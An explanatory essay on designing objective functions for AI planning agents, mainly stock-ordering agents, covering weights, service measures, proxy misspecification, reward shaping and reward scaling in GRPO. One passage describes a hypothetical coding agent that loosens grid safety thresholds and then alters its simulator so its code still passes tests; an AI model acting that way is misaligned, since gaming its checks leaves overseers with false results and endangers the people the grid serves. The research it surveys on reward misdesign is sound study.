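# Designing objective functions for AI planning agents: weighting competing goals and avoiding short-sighted optimisation

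## How a planning agent trades one goal against another

An objective function is a formula that gives every possible plan a single score so that a program can compare plans. A planning agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to score well on such a formula. Planning agents route vehicles, schedule factories and decide how much stock a shop or warehouse should order. A good formula is hard to write when goals conflict, as they do in stock ordering. Extra stock ties up money and space, but customers leave if the shelves are empty. No order quantity is best on both counts, so whoever builds the agent has to state in numbers how much extra stock is worth holding to keep the shelves fuller.

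### Optimisers, trained policies and language models

The oldest kind of planning agent is the mathematical optimiser, which takes a demand forecast and a list of costs and computes the order with the lowest expected total cost. Until recently, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba used this method to order a large part of the stock for its Tmall shopping site. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls the method predict-then-optimise, in which one program estimates demand from recent sales and a standard solver then finds the best order for each product. A team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the system.

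Reinforcement learning instead chooses orders by learning a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. A program places orders in a simulator, receives a score for them, and adjusts the rule towards the orders that scored well. Researchers call the score a reward function, which is another name for the objective function. The Alibaba team replayed past demand through a simulated warehouse, using 50,000 product histories of 90 days each in one round of training. The basic form of their neural network outputs a target for total stock, and the order makes up the difference between that target and the stock already on hand or on its way.

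A language model with tools is the newest kind of planning agent. It reads sales records and stock levels as text, calls forecasting or optimising programs where it has them, and proposes or places the order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared several ways of dividing this work on 1,320 test problems, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored 0.494 on its own and 0.538 when it was given a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Feeding the model's demand estimates into the conventional algorithm gave 0.501, but each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.02, so this is not a clear improvement on the model alone. For this model at least, the clear gain came from letting it correct the algorithm's recommendation.

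All of these agents can work for the same objective, so a badly written objective will misdirect any of them. In *gym-invmgmt*, Barati and Hu (2026) ran optimisers, trained policies and a language-model controller in one family of simulated supply networks under one reward: each period's profit after purchasing, operating, holding and shortage costs. An optimiser that planned against many demand scenarios did best among the methods that could not see the future, partly because it had access to the demand forecast, but it needed far more computing at each decision than the trained policies did. The language model could only set the parameters of an ordering rule within bounds, and it was more useful as a diagnostic than as an independent orderer.

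### Where companies use planning agents in 2026

A few large retailers already let trained policies order stock at scale. By October 2025, Alibaba's policy covered every product that the company itself stocks and sells on Tmall, more than a million product-warehouse pairs. *ORPR* (2025) reports that Alibaba's rival JD.com was using a model to manage 331 items that month, after a 30-day field experiment. The model was trained first with operations research, the mathematics of planning, and then with reinforcement learning.

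American retailers are following, with varying autonomy. Dollar General is using AI to connect forecasting, replenishment and allocation across 21,000 stores and 34 distribution centres, according to Stroh (2026) in *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*. Macy's is moving an AI forecasting layer from pilot to wider use in its replenishment, as Stroh reported in *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (2026). But a forecast alone does not determine how much to order. That also requires a rule for how much stock a given forecast justifies, and the rule contains a trade-off whether or not anyone wrote it down.

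Most firms are at an earlier stage. In The Hackett Group's *Supply Chain AI Adoption Becomes Pervasive as Cost and Modernization Pressures Intensify*, 15% of organisations had put AI into advanced inventory optimisation and another 68% were piloting it. Older planning software is far more common, but BCG's *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (2026) found that relatively few companies had made consistent gains from their investment in it. Managers also hesitate to let AI make the final decision. In a survey by the software vendor RELEX, summarised in Food Logistics' *AI Moves from Experimentation to Operational Decision Making*, 54% of retail and manufacturing leaders wanted AI to recommend and people to decide, and only 10% would trust AI to make decisions fully independently.

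These figures come from firms that sell software or advice and count "AI" loosely, but the trend is still fairly clear. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects spending on supply-chain software with agentic AI to rise from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. As the software takes over ordering, the people who work with it spend more of their time deciding what it should aim for. In *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026), Duncan Angove, chief executive of the vendor Blue Yonder, says that operators now express "intent, guardrails, objectives" instead of clicking through screens.

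### Weights, constraints and efficient plans

An objective for stock ordering needs at least two measures, one for too much stock and one for too little. In the simplest version the agent minimises

cost per week = h × (average units left over) + p × (average units short).

The holding cost h is the cost of keeping one unit in stock for one period, and the shortage penalty p is the charge for each unit of demand left unmet for one period. Both are weights, h on the stock held and p on the unmet demand, and only their ratio affects the agent's choice. If h is $1 per week and p is $9 per week, the agent will carry up to nine extra units for a week to spare one customer a week's wait. It would do the same if h were $2 and p were $18.

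Alibaba's objective has the same structure but combines different measures, the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the number of days an average unit stays on hand. In the offline tests that Xie and colleagues describe, a 1% fall in the out-of-stock measure was worth roughly as much as a two-day fall in time on hand. The right rate can differ between products. Alibaba puts availability first for bestsellers and fast turnover first for slow sellers.

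A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet, whatever its score. If a stockroom holds only 150 units, the agent must reject any plan that stores more, however much that plan would save. A weight, by contrast, lets the agent accept a little more shortage whenever the saving elsewhere is large enough.

A plan is Pareto-efficient if no change would improve it on one goal without making it worse on another. Many plans are inefficient, and an agent can improve them without sacrificing any goal. Choosing among efficient plans means trading one goal against another, and the weights determine which plan the agent picks.

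### One product, ordered weekly

Suppose a shop sells a single product. Weekly demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30. Every Monday the agent orders enough to bring stock up to a target S, and the goods arrive immediately. Customers who find the shelf empty wait until the next Monday. Each unit left at the end of a week costs h = $1, and each unit of demand still waiting costs p dollars.

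These assumptions leave out much of real life, but they make it possible to calculate the best target exactly. Because the agent can bring stock back to S every Monday, the best target for one week is the best target for every week. The purchase price does not affect the best target, because customers wait instead of leaving, so in the long run the shop buys as many units as people want, whatever S is. Francis Edgeworth posed a version of this problem in 1888, for a bank deciding how much cash to keep against withdrawals.

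To find the best S, consider adding one more unit to it. If demand turns out higher than S, the extra unit serves a customer who would have waited, and saves p. If demand turns out at or below S, the extra unit sits on the shelf and costs h. Write F(S) for the chance that demand does not exceed S, which is the chance of not running out that week. Adding a unit pays as long as

p × (1 − F(S)) > h × F(S).

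Take p = $9 and a target of 120. Demand exceeds 120 in about 25% of weeks, so one more unit saves $2.27 a week on average and costs $0.75. The target should rise. At 150, demand exceeds the target in fewer than 5% of weeks; one more unit saves $0.43 and costs $0.95, so the target is already too high. The best target lies where the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

F(S) = p / (p + h).

With p = 9 and h = 1, the chance of not running out should be 90%. If demand is normally distributed, the target is S = 100 + 30z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that covers that share of weeks. For 90%, z is 1.28 and S is 138.

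Current research uses the same rule as a benchmark. Xie and colleagues tested their learning algorithms on artificial demand, with a shortage penalty of 0.9 and a holding cost of 0.1. When each day's demand was drawn independently from one fixed distribution, they used the rule to calculate the optimal stock target and measured how far the trained policies fell short of it.

The average shortage follows from the bell curve as 30 × [φ(z) − z(1 − F(S))], where φ(z) is the height of the standard curve at z. The average leftover is that figure plus S − 100, since stock minus demand has to balance on average. Six penalties give these results:

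| Shortage penalty p | Chance of not running out | Stock target S | Average units left over | Average units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| $4 | 80% | 125 | 29 | 3.3 |
| $9 | 90% | 138 | 40 | 1.4 |
| $19 | 95% | 149 | 50 | 0.6 |
| $99 | 99% | 170 | 70 | 0.1 |
| $999 | 99.9% | 193 | 93 | 0.01 |

The second column shows the cycle service level. People also use "service level" to mean the share of units supplied from stock, which gives different figures for the same targets.

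Every row is an efficient plan. Alternating between targets of 118 and 158 would be inefficient. The average target is still 138, but the shop ends up with about 41 units left over and nearly twice the shortage of the steady plan, so any positive weights would favour the steady plan. The choice between rows depends on the weights, which can't be settled by arithmetic. Shops that order up to 125 and up to 170 can both be making perfect use of their information.

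The penalties climb much faster than the targets. Raising the target from 90% to 99% takes a penalty eleven times as high, and raising it to 99.9% takes about ten times that. This is because the chance of running out is h / (p + h), so once p is large, cutting that chance to a tenth means multiplying p by about ten. Someone who specifies 99.9% because it looks only slightly better than 99% is therefore telling the agent that making one customer wait a week is as bad as leaving 999 units on the shelf for a week.

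Higher targets also require more stock. Moving from the 90% row to the 99% row adds 30 units of leftover stock and removes about 1.3 units of shortage, or some 23 units of stock for each unit of shortage avoided. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds another 23 units of stock but removes less than a tenth of a unit of shortage, a ratio of around 250 to one. At any target S on the curve, a small increase adds F(S) / (1 − F(S)) units of leftover stock per unit of shortage avoided, and at the best target this ratio equals p / h. The choice of weights therefore determines where the agent stops adding stock, because it stops once avoiding another unit of shortage would add more than p / h units of leftover stock.

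### Myopic agents and narrow agents

The formula usually leaves out something that matters, although the example assumes it is complete. The true objective is what the people responsible want, and the formula they give the agent is a proxy for it. The proxy can leave things out in two separate ways.

A myopic agent counts too few future periods. Barati and Hu's simulator has a setting in which customers remember empty shelves. Each period with a stockout multiplies their goodwill, and with it their future demand, by 0.90, while each good period multiplies it by only 1.01, so one bad period takes about eleven good ones to repair. An agent that scores only the current period counts the shortage penalty but not the lost sales that follow, so it will run down stock too readily. The weekly shop above avoids this problem because its customers always come back and its deliveries arrive at once,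 but few real shops work this way.

A narrow agent's objective covers too few goals or sites. A warehouse agent scored only on its own holding cost can score well while the stores it supplies run out of stock. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, warn of systems that optimise within disconnected functions, and say that a poorly governed autonomous system can make wrong decisions "at greater speed and scale".

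The two faults can produce the same symptom, an empty shelf, but they need different repairs. If the warehouse agent's score leaves out the stores' shortages, giving it a year's horizon does nothing for the stores. Adding those shortages to the score does little good if the agent plans only one week ahead and deliveries take three. A proxy with the right horizon and goals can still misweight those goals, meaning it gives them the wrong relative importance. The harm from misweighting depends on how far off the weights are.

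### The claim that agents abolish the trade-off

Some advocates of AI agents think trading one goal against another is becoming unnecessary. The consulting firm BCG wrote in 2026 that companies have traditionally managed through trade-offs, such as accepting lower service in return for lower inventory, and that "AI agents break those compromises" by expanding the range of feasible decisions. Its example is a consumer goods company whose agents recommended transfers between distribution centres and stores and expedited orders. Fill rates and in-stock levels rose, and administration costs fell by 40% to 60%.

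This is partly right, because a company that orders badly can improve on every goal at once, and better information can do the same for a company that orders well. Suppose a better forecast cuts the standard deviation of weekly demand in the example from 30 units to 20. At p = $9, the target falls from 138 units to 126, average leftover stock falls from 40 units to 27, and average shortage falls from 1.4 units to 0.9.

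The shop could instead have used the gain to keep shortage at 1.4 units and cut leftover stock to 23, or to keep leftover stock at 40 and cut shortage to about 0.2. The forecast shifted the whole set of efficient plans but did not determine which one to use. The account of BCG's consumer goods case doesn't give the company's stock levels before and after, so it is unclear whether the company moved along its old curve by holding more stock or reached a new curve by improving service with the same stock or less.

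Alibaba's results are better evidence that the curve can move. In a July 2024 pilot, the trained policy reduced stockout rates by 0.83% and turnover time by 9.53 days, relative to products that stayed on the old system. The company had picked the pilot products because they were in trouble, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much other products would improve. The April 2025 rollout measurably improved only one of the two goals. Compared with a simulation of the old system, the policy cut turnover time by one day for international products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts.

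BCG says that when a supplier misses a delivery, its agents send managers a ranked list of scenarios. Ranking a low-cost scenario against a reliable one requires some rate of exchange between cost and service. The firm also says that wider redesign requires "cross-organizational tradeoffs that only the CEO has the authority to resolve". In a separate guide for executives, BCG describes future agents that "balance revenue, cost, and service", which fairly describes an objective function with three weights.

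In Alibaba's offline tests, the choice between two closely matched policy designs depended on the rate at which stockouts were traded against turnover. Compared with the design Alibaba later deployed, the rival, which was trained by a different method, left products out of stock on 2.18% more days but turned stock over 2.81 days faster. Alibaba's rate treats 1% of stockouts as worth two days of turnover, and at that rate the deployed design scores better. The rival scores better at a rate of one day, and the two are level at about 1.3 days. Both designs were trained at the two-day rate, and retraining them at another would change these figures somewhat. Alibaba still relies on a rate. Staff set goals for service and turnover in the company's operating system, and the software converts those goals into reward weights.

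## Choosing what to measure

Whether a weight is high or low depends on the measure it multiplies. In the weekly shop, the agent pays $9 for each unit of demand still waiting at the end of a week, and its best stock target is 138 units. If the manager instead charges $9 for each week in which anything runs out, the best target falls to about 8 units, because a shortage now costs $9 however many customers have to wait, and preventing it would take far more than $9 worth of stock. To bring the target back to 138, the manager would have to charge about $154 for each week with a shortage.

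### From outcomes to measures

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) splits writing an objective for a self-driving car into two steps. The designer first identifies everything that matters about a drive and finds a number for each item, then combines the numbers into one score. The items listed in the paper include collisions, journey time, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car.

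The same order of work suits a stock-ordering agent. The manager first asks everyone affected by the orders what they would notice if ordering went badly. Finance will mention cash, and the people who unload the lorries will mention other problems. The answers should describe results, such as customers going without, not practices, such as ordering early. Each result then needs a measure with a unit and a time period.

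| What people care about | Possible measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get what they came for | Units short per week | Ignores which products run short |
| Stock ties up money and space | Average units left over | Ignores the peak, which may overflow the stockroom |
| Food goes to waste | Units thrown away per week | The holding cost may already include spoilage |
| Staff have to unload deliveries | Deliveries per week | Ignores deliveries at bad hours |
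| Branches get fair treatment | Gap between best- and worst-served branch | Zero when every branch does equally badly |

Finally, the manager checks for gaps by imagining each result at its worst, with everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the score gets worse. To find double counting, the manager takes a single event, such as a carton of milk expiring, and counts how many terms of the objective it changes.

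### Two meanings of "90% service"

Even a familiar measure can be ambiguous. If the shop's owner asks for 90% service, an engineer could take this to mean the cycle service level, the share of order cycles (here, weeks) in which nothing runs out. It could also mean the fill rate, the share of demanded units that customers get straight from stock.

For a cycle service level of 90%, the target is 138, as before. For a fill rate of 90%, customers can be left waiting for 10 of the 100 units they demand in an average week. The formula for average shortage then gives

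30 × [φ(z) − z(1 − F(S))] = 10,

so the bracket must equal one third. That happens at z = 0.14, and the target is 104.

| Meaning of "90% service" | Stock target S | Safety stock | Weeks with a shortage | Fill rate | Average units left over | Implied penalty p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle service level | 138 | 38 | 10% | 98.6% | 40 | $9 |
| Fill rate | 104 | 4 | 44% | 90% | 14 | $1.25 |

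Safety stock, the part of the stock target above average demand, differs about ninefold between the two readings. The fill rate is much easier to satisfy because most shortages are small compared with a week's sales. With the better forecast described earlier, which cuts the standard deviation to 20 units, the stock target is 126 on the cycle reading but only 96 on the fill-rate reading. On the fill-rate reading, the shop could therefore meet its 90% target while stocking less than it sells in an average week.

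The right measure depends on how the harm arises. If each waiting customer is a separate loss, the fill rate tracks the harm better. The cycle service level is better when one missing part stops an assembly line, because the size of the shortage then hardly matters. Alibaba's measure, the share of days that end with a product out of stock, resembles the cycle service level in that it does not reflect how many customers went without the product.

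### Averages that hide neglected products

Suppose the shop adds a second product with the same demand and the same $9 penalty, but a holding cost of $4 because it needs refrigeration. The first product still gets a cycle service level of 90%, but the second gets only 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, with a target of 115.

The average fill rate of the two products is 96%, so a manager who tracks only the average will see nothing wrong. With nine products like the first and one like the second, the average rises to 98%, but the refrigerated product still runs out in almost one week in three.

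The agent has optimised its objective correctly, because concentrating shortages on the product that costs most to hold is the cheapest way to reach that 96% average. Giving both products the same fill rate would raise holding costs from $124 a week to $137. Whether that is worth paying depends on who buys the second product. A pharmacy might want to keep refrigerated medicines in stock at least as reliably as shampoo. In that case a $9 penalty is too low for the medicines, and a cycle service level of 90% would require a penalty of $36.

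Some recent supply-chain models include reducing inequality of service as a goal in its own right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation*, Rachman, Tingey and colleagues (2025) train agents on networks of factories, warehouses and markets to raise profit, cut greenhouse-gas emissions and reduce service-level inequality. They define this inequality as the cumulative gap in the rate of demand fulfilment across markets. They note that fair distribution gained attention with COVID-19 vaccines, but that social goals remain rare in this field. In one review they cite, only 15.4% of inventory studies covered economic, environmental and social goals together.

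The group's follow-up, *MIRACL* (Rachman, Tingey and colleagues, 2026), keeps the three goals as separate entries in the reward. At each step, the agent also receives the average inequality, along with stock levels and outstanding orders. It needs the inequality figure to detect an imbalance and correct it.

The same measure would work across products. In the refrigerated example, the fill rates are 98.6% and 94.1%, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. The gap can only supplement a measure of service, because serving both products equally badly also closes it. If the shop can specify the lowest acceptable service, a minimum for each product is simpler.

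### Goals left out of the objective

Leaving a goal out gives it a weight of zero. If the shop's objective had no shortage term, the rule p / (p + h) would give a cycle service level of zero and the agent would order nothing. Anyone would notice that, but an objective that omits freshness or the staff's time can look sensible for months.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete, and each has a minimum value. The person gives the agent a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. The agent then keeps changing the world, within the resource limit, to maximise the proxy.

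If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lower bound. As long as an omitted attribute is above that bound, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to improve one that the objective includes, so the process has not yet converged.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best plan sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. An agent told to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. The mistake is easy to miss because this proxy and the true total can rise together at first.

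Their main theorem concerns how bad things can get. Pick any level of true value, however low. Under two conditions, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below that level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses:

1. The states that respect the resource limit and reach any given level of true value must form a closed and bounded set. In other words, a large enough change in any direction is either unaffordable or makes things worse than that level.
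2. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

When the first condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Each further unit of resource given to one attribute adds less value than the last, while taking that unit from other attributes loses more and more value.

These conditions often fail. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example with two goods, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. An agent that maximises the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so true value is also about 4.25. This is a clear loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, because y could fall by only 2 before reaching zero.

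As Neth points out, the first condition also excludes any case in which true value has a lower limit. This matters for ordering, since the worst a shop can do is lose all its business. The condition also fails when the exchange is always favourable. For example, if resources move one for one from x to y, and y is worth twice as much as x, an agent that maximises only y does no harm.

Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check. If an omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today, then maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. For each omitted item, the shop can ask whether any gain elsewhere could make up for that item falling to its worst possible level. If none could, the item belongs in the objective or needs a limit. Like the original theorem, this result concerns the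 long run and does not show how soon the harm arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two remedies. The agent can keep every omitted attribute at its present level, or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. The second remedy works only if the agent wastes no resources and makes changes slowly enough between revisions. Neth objects that choosing the right attributes each time requires measuring all of them, and people use proxies because they can't do that. The objection has less force for a shop, where a manager who can't measure customers' goodwill every week may still be able to survey it twice a year and adjust the objective.

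A designer may be unable to specify a complete objective for a very capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe if it depends only on outcomes. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in case the first ones prove unattainable. In a complex environment, this is more information than a designer could supply.

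Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds to reduce them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Their theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, or at best helps only with those in the same cluster, which probably overstates the difficulty. They also show that an imperfect objective can still produce good results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An ordering agent that can only choose a quantity is limited in this way, but a language model that can also edit the stock records is much less limited.

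An objective function can include every relevant goal and still cause serious errors if it weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. An agent optimising such a proxy always ends at an efficient plan, or as close to one as it can get. But for any efficient plan, however little people value it, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and values both, yet it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The result shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training or careless design would produce one.

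### Goals counted twice

An objective can also count the same goal more than once. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving objective with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalise damage to the car, but neither can simply be removed, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. They fix this by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, then removing the repairs part, which the repair penalty already covers.

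In the shop, double counting usually begins with a reasonable request. Suppose the $9 penalty for each unit short already includes the goodwill lost when a customer waits, and every customer who waits complains. If the customer-service team then asks for a $9 charge per complaint, the agent treats each unit short as costing $18. Its stock target rises from 138 to 149, and average leftover stock rises by about 9 units. By the owner's valuation, the shop is paying $2.60 a week too much, about 5% of its combined holding and shortage costs.

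The overlap is harder to see when the two measures use different units or come from different departments. A finance team may set the holding cost at $1 partly to cover spoilage, while the store's managers add a separate term for waste. Removing spoilage from the holding cost avoids counting it twice while still addressing both teams' concerns.

### Rewarding outcomes or rewarding behaviour

Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." People who know a trade are often tempted to reward good practice as well as good results. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed on self-driving cars rewarded behaviour, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is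 behaving unpredictably.

Suppose the shop's manager notices that well-run shops have full shelves and adds a bonus of 50 cents for each unit left at the end of the week. The bonus cancels half the holding cost, so the best cycle service level becomes 9 / 9.5, or 95%. The target rises to 149, the same overshoot as in the complaints example.

Researchers call such additions reward shaping. They have a legitimate use, because a learning agent may place thousands of orders before it happens on a sequence that pays off weeks later, and a hint along the way can shorten the search. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

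γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the objective multiplies each further period's rewards. Any policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it. Bonuses of any other form carry no such guarantee, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that broke this rule.

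The bonus is harmless because its parts cancel. The first period adds γΦ for the state the agent enters, and the second period, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even the ranking of the inferior policies stays the same, since every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

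This method can repair the manager's bonus. Let the potential be 50 cents per unit on the shelf, and ignore discounting. If stock goes from 20 units to 60 and then to 30, the agent gains $20 and then loses $15. When the task ends, the potential must drop to zero, so the agent loses another $15. The total is −$10, the same as for any other path that starts at 20 units. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this condition on the final state comes from later work and was not part of the 1999 theorem. Without it, an agent that finished the year with 200 units on the shelf would keep $100 of credit for them.

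Rewarding a means directly can do far more damage than an extra 11 units of stock. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state with no reward. After a long wait, it can reach a preparatory state, which gives a reward of −1 per period. From there it can reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. If the goal's reward is 200 and the wait averages 100 periods, the optimal policy averages a reward of about 2 per period.

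Now suppose the designer rewards the preparatory state with 10, a twentieth of the goal's reward, because preparation leads to the goal. The agent can collect 10 per period by staying there, so it never goes on to the goal. Its true reward is −1 per period, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect, if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They expect similar failures wherever large rewards are rare and the agent can stay in an intermediate state whose true reward is negative.

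For example, an agent that decides how much stock a warehouse releases to stores before the holiday season may do best by keeping the goods if it earns a reward for being well stocked. If the designer used the same reward as a potential, the agent would be rewarded for filling the warehouse, get little or nothing for keeping it full, and receive a penalty for emptying it that cancels the earlier reward.

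Designers can also keep their domain knowledge out of the reward. Knox and colleagues cite textbook advice to build it into the agent's initial policy instead. Alibaba's network does something close to this by outputting a target stock level, which gives the agent a sensible form of ordering rule from the start without rewarding it for using that rule.

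## Setting the weights from costs and service targets

A weight means nothing until someone states the unit and range of the measure it multiplies. Suppose the owner of the weekly shop has settled on two measures, the fill rate and the weekly holding cost, and considers them equally important. An engineer writes

score = 0.5 × (fill rate) − 0.5 × (holding cost in dollars).

The best stock target under this formula is about 30 units, against average demand of 100. The fill rate is then about 30%, so in an average week 70 units of demand wait until Monday.

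### Equal weights on unequal scales

The fill rate can only vary between 0 and 1, while the holding cost can vary by $100 or more. Going from meeting no demand to meeting all of it adds 0.5 to the score, the same as saving $1 of holding cost.

Serving one more unit from stock raises the fill rate by 0.01, because average demand is 100. Raising the stock target S by one unit therefore improves the objective as long as 0.01 × (1 − F(S)) exceeds F(S). The agent stops where F(S) = 1/101, which puts the target 2.33 standard deviations below average demand. The engineer has in effect set the shortage penalty at one cent per unit.

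Changing the units changes the result, even though both weights stay at 0.5:

| Fill rate written as | Holding cost written in | Implied penalty per unit short | Stock target | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction (0 to 1) | Dollars | $0.01 | 30 | 30% |
| Percentage (0 to 100) | Dollars | $1 | 100 | 88% |
| Fraction (0 to 1) | Thousands of dollars | $10 | 140 | 98.7% |
| Percentage (0 to 100) | Thousands of dollars | $1,000 | 193 | 99.99% |

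The third version looks sensible, but only by luck. People also tend to give different attributes equal weights, and *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) describes this tendency as one of the main biases in this kind of judgement.

### Pricing every goal in money

The most direct way to set the weights is to express every goal in dollars. If the shop gives each customer who has to wait a $7 voucher, and handling the late order takes $2 of staff time, the shortage penalty is $9. If an item costs $200, and capital, space and insurance cost the shop 26% of that per year, holding the item costs $52 a year, or $1 a week.

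Once both goals are in dollars, their units of measurement no longer distort the trade-off, and an accountant can check each figure separately. Designers can add a new goal, such as reducing waste, at its own price without revising the others. The time periods still have to match. If someone entered the yearly holding cost of $52 as the weekly cost, the best target would fall from 138 units to 69.

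Goodwill and fairness between branches are harder to price. A firm can survey customers or estimate how many leave after a stockout, but the estimate may be so rough that managers would rather set a service target. Bijvank (2014) says in *Periodic review inventory systems with a service level criterion* that service targets are more common in practice than models with a full set of costs, although researchers mostly study the cost models.

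### Rescaling by range

Designers who lack prices often rescale each measure so that its worst value counts as 0 and its best as 1:

rescaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst).

Rachman and colleagues rescaled the rewards for one of the methods they tested on supply chains. They ran profit, emissions and service inequality as separate goals and used the highest and lowest values from those runs to set the scales. They then trained the agent with 21 evenly spread combinations of weights. Rescaling suits the task of producing a varied set of plans for someone to choose from, because no single combination of weights has to be right.

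It is much riskier when the agent will act on one set of weights, because the ranges then help to determine the trade-off. The shop's ranges depend on which stock targets the analyst includes in the comparison. With equal weights on the rescaled measures, three choices give three different answers:

| Stock targets compared | Range of average shortage | Range of holding cost | Implied penalty | Best target |
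|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 0 to 100 units | $0 to $100 | $1 | 100 |
| 0 to 300 | 0 to 100 units | $0 to $200 | $2 | 113 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 to 12 units | $12 to $100 | $7.36 | 135 |

Renting a bigger stockroom could move the shop from the first row to the second, which would raise its target even though the owner's preferences had not changed.

Changing the range of targets compared can also reverse the ranking of two plans. When the targets range from 0 to 200, a target of 100 scores 0.88 and a target of 125 scores 0.84. Dropping the targets below 100, which nobody would choose anyway, changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.77, so the target of 125 now ranks higher.

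Rescaling also removes the effect of prices. If the shop charged $9 for each unit short and then divided both costs by their ranges across targets from 0 to 200, the $9 would cancel out and the implied penalty would be $1, as in the first row of the table. A team that has already priced its goals should keep their relative scale.

The worst end of a range is often hard to establish. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) minimises several measures. It finds the best value of each easily, by minimising that measure alone, but it has to approximate the worst value. The approximation tends to be an overestimate, which can squeeze the rescaled measure into a small part of its scale. The paper also considers alternatives, such as using the worst value seen so far in training, but these give a range that can change as training goes on.

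Some designers set the weights from a sample. For *MOON-RL* (2026), a method for optimising several objectives at once, the designers looked at a small set of feasible designs and picked simple multipliers that brought the objectives to similar sizes. In one problem the multipliers were 0.1, 0.2 and 20. This stops one objective from swamping the others, but it reflects little of what anyone wants.

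### Scale in reinforcement learning

Learned policies can fail like the equal-weights shop, and the unequal scales may be harder to notice. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. The program adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model towards the above-average answers. A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within the group.

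*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strong this effect is. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. In one example, a model trained with ordinary GRPO used no Japanese characters and scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, another language model rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the two together, the figure rose to 69%.

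Dividing each reward by its spread gives the rewards similar influence, which may not be what the designer wanted. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total and changes only its divisor, which affects how far the model moves after each group of answers but not the trade-off between rewards. In the paper's worked example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance behind the usual divisor, so that reward largely determines the size of the step. Averaged across four coding tests, CorrGRPO scored between 1 and 2.6 percentage points higher, depending on model size, than a method that rescales each reward separately.

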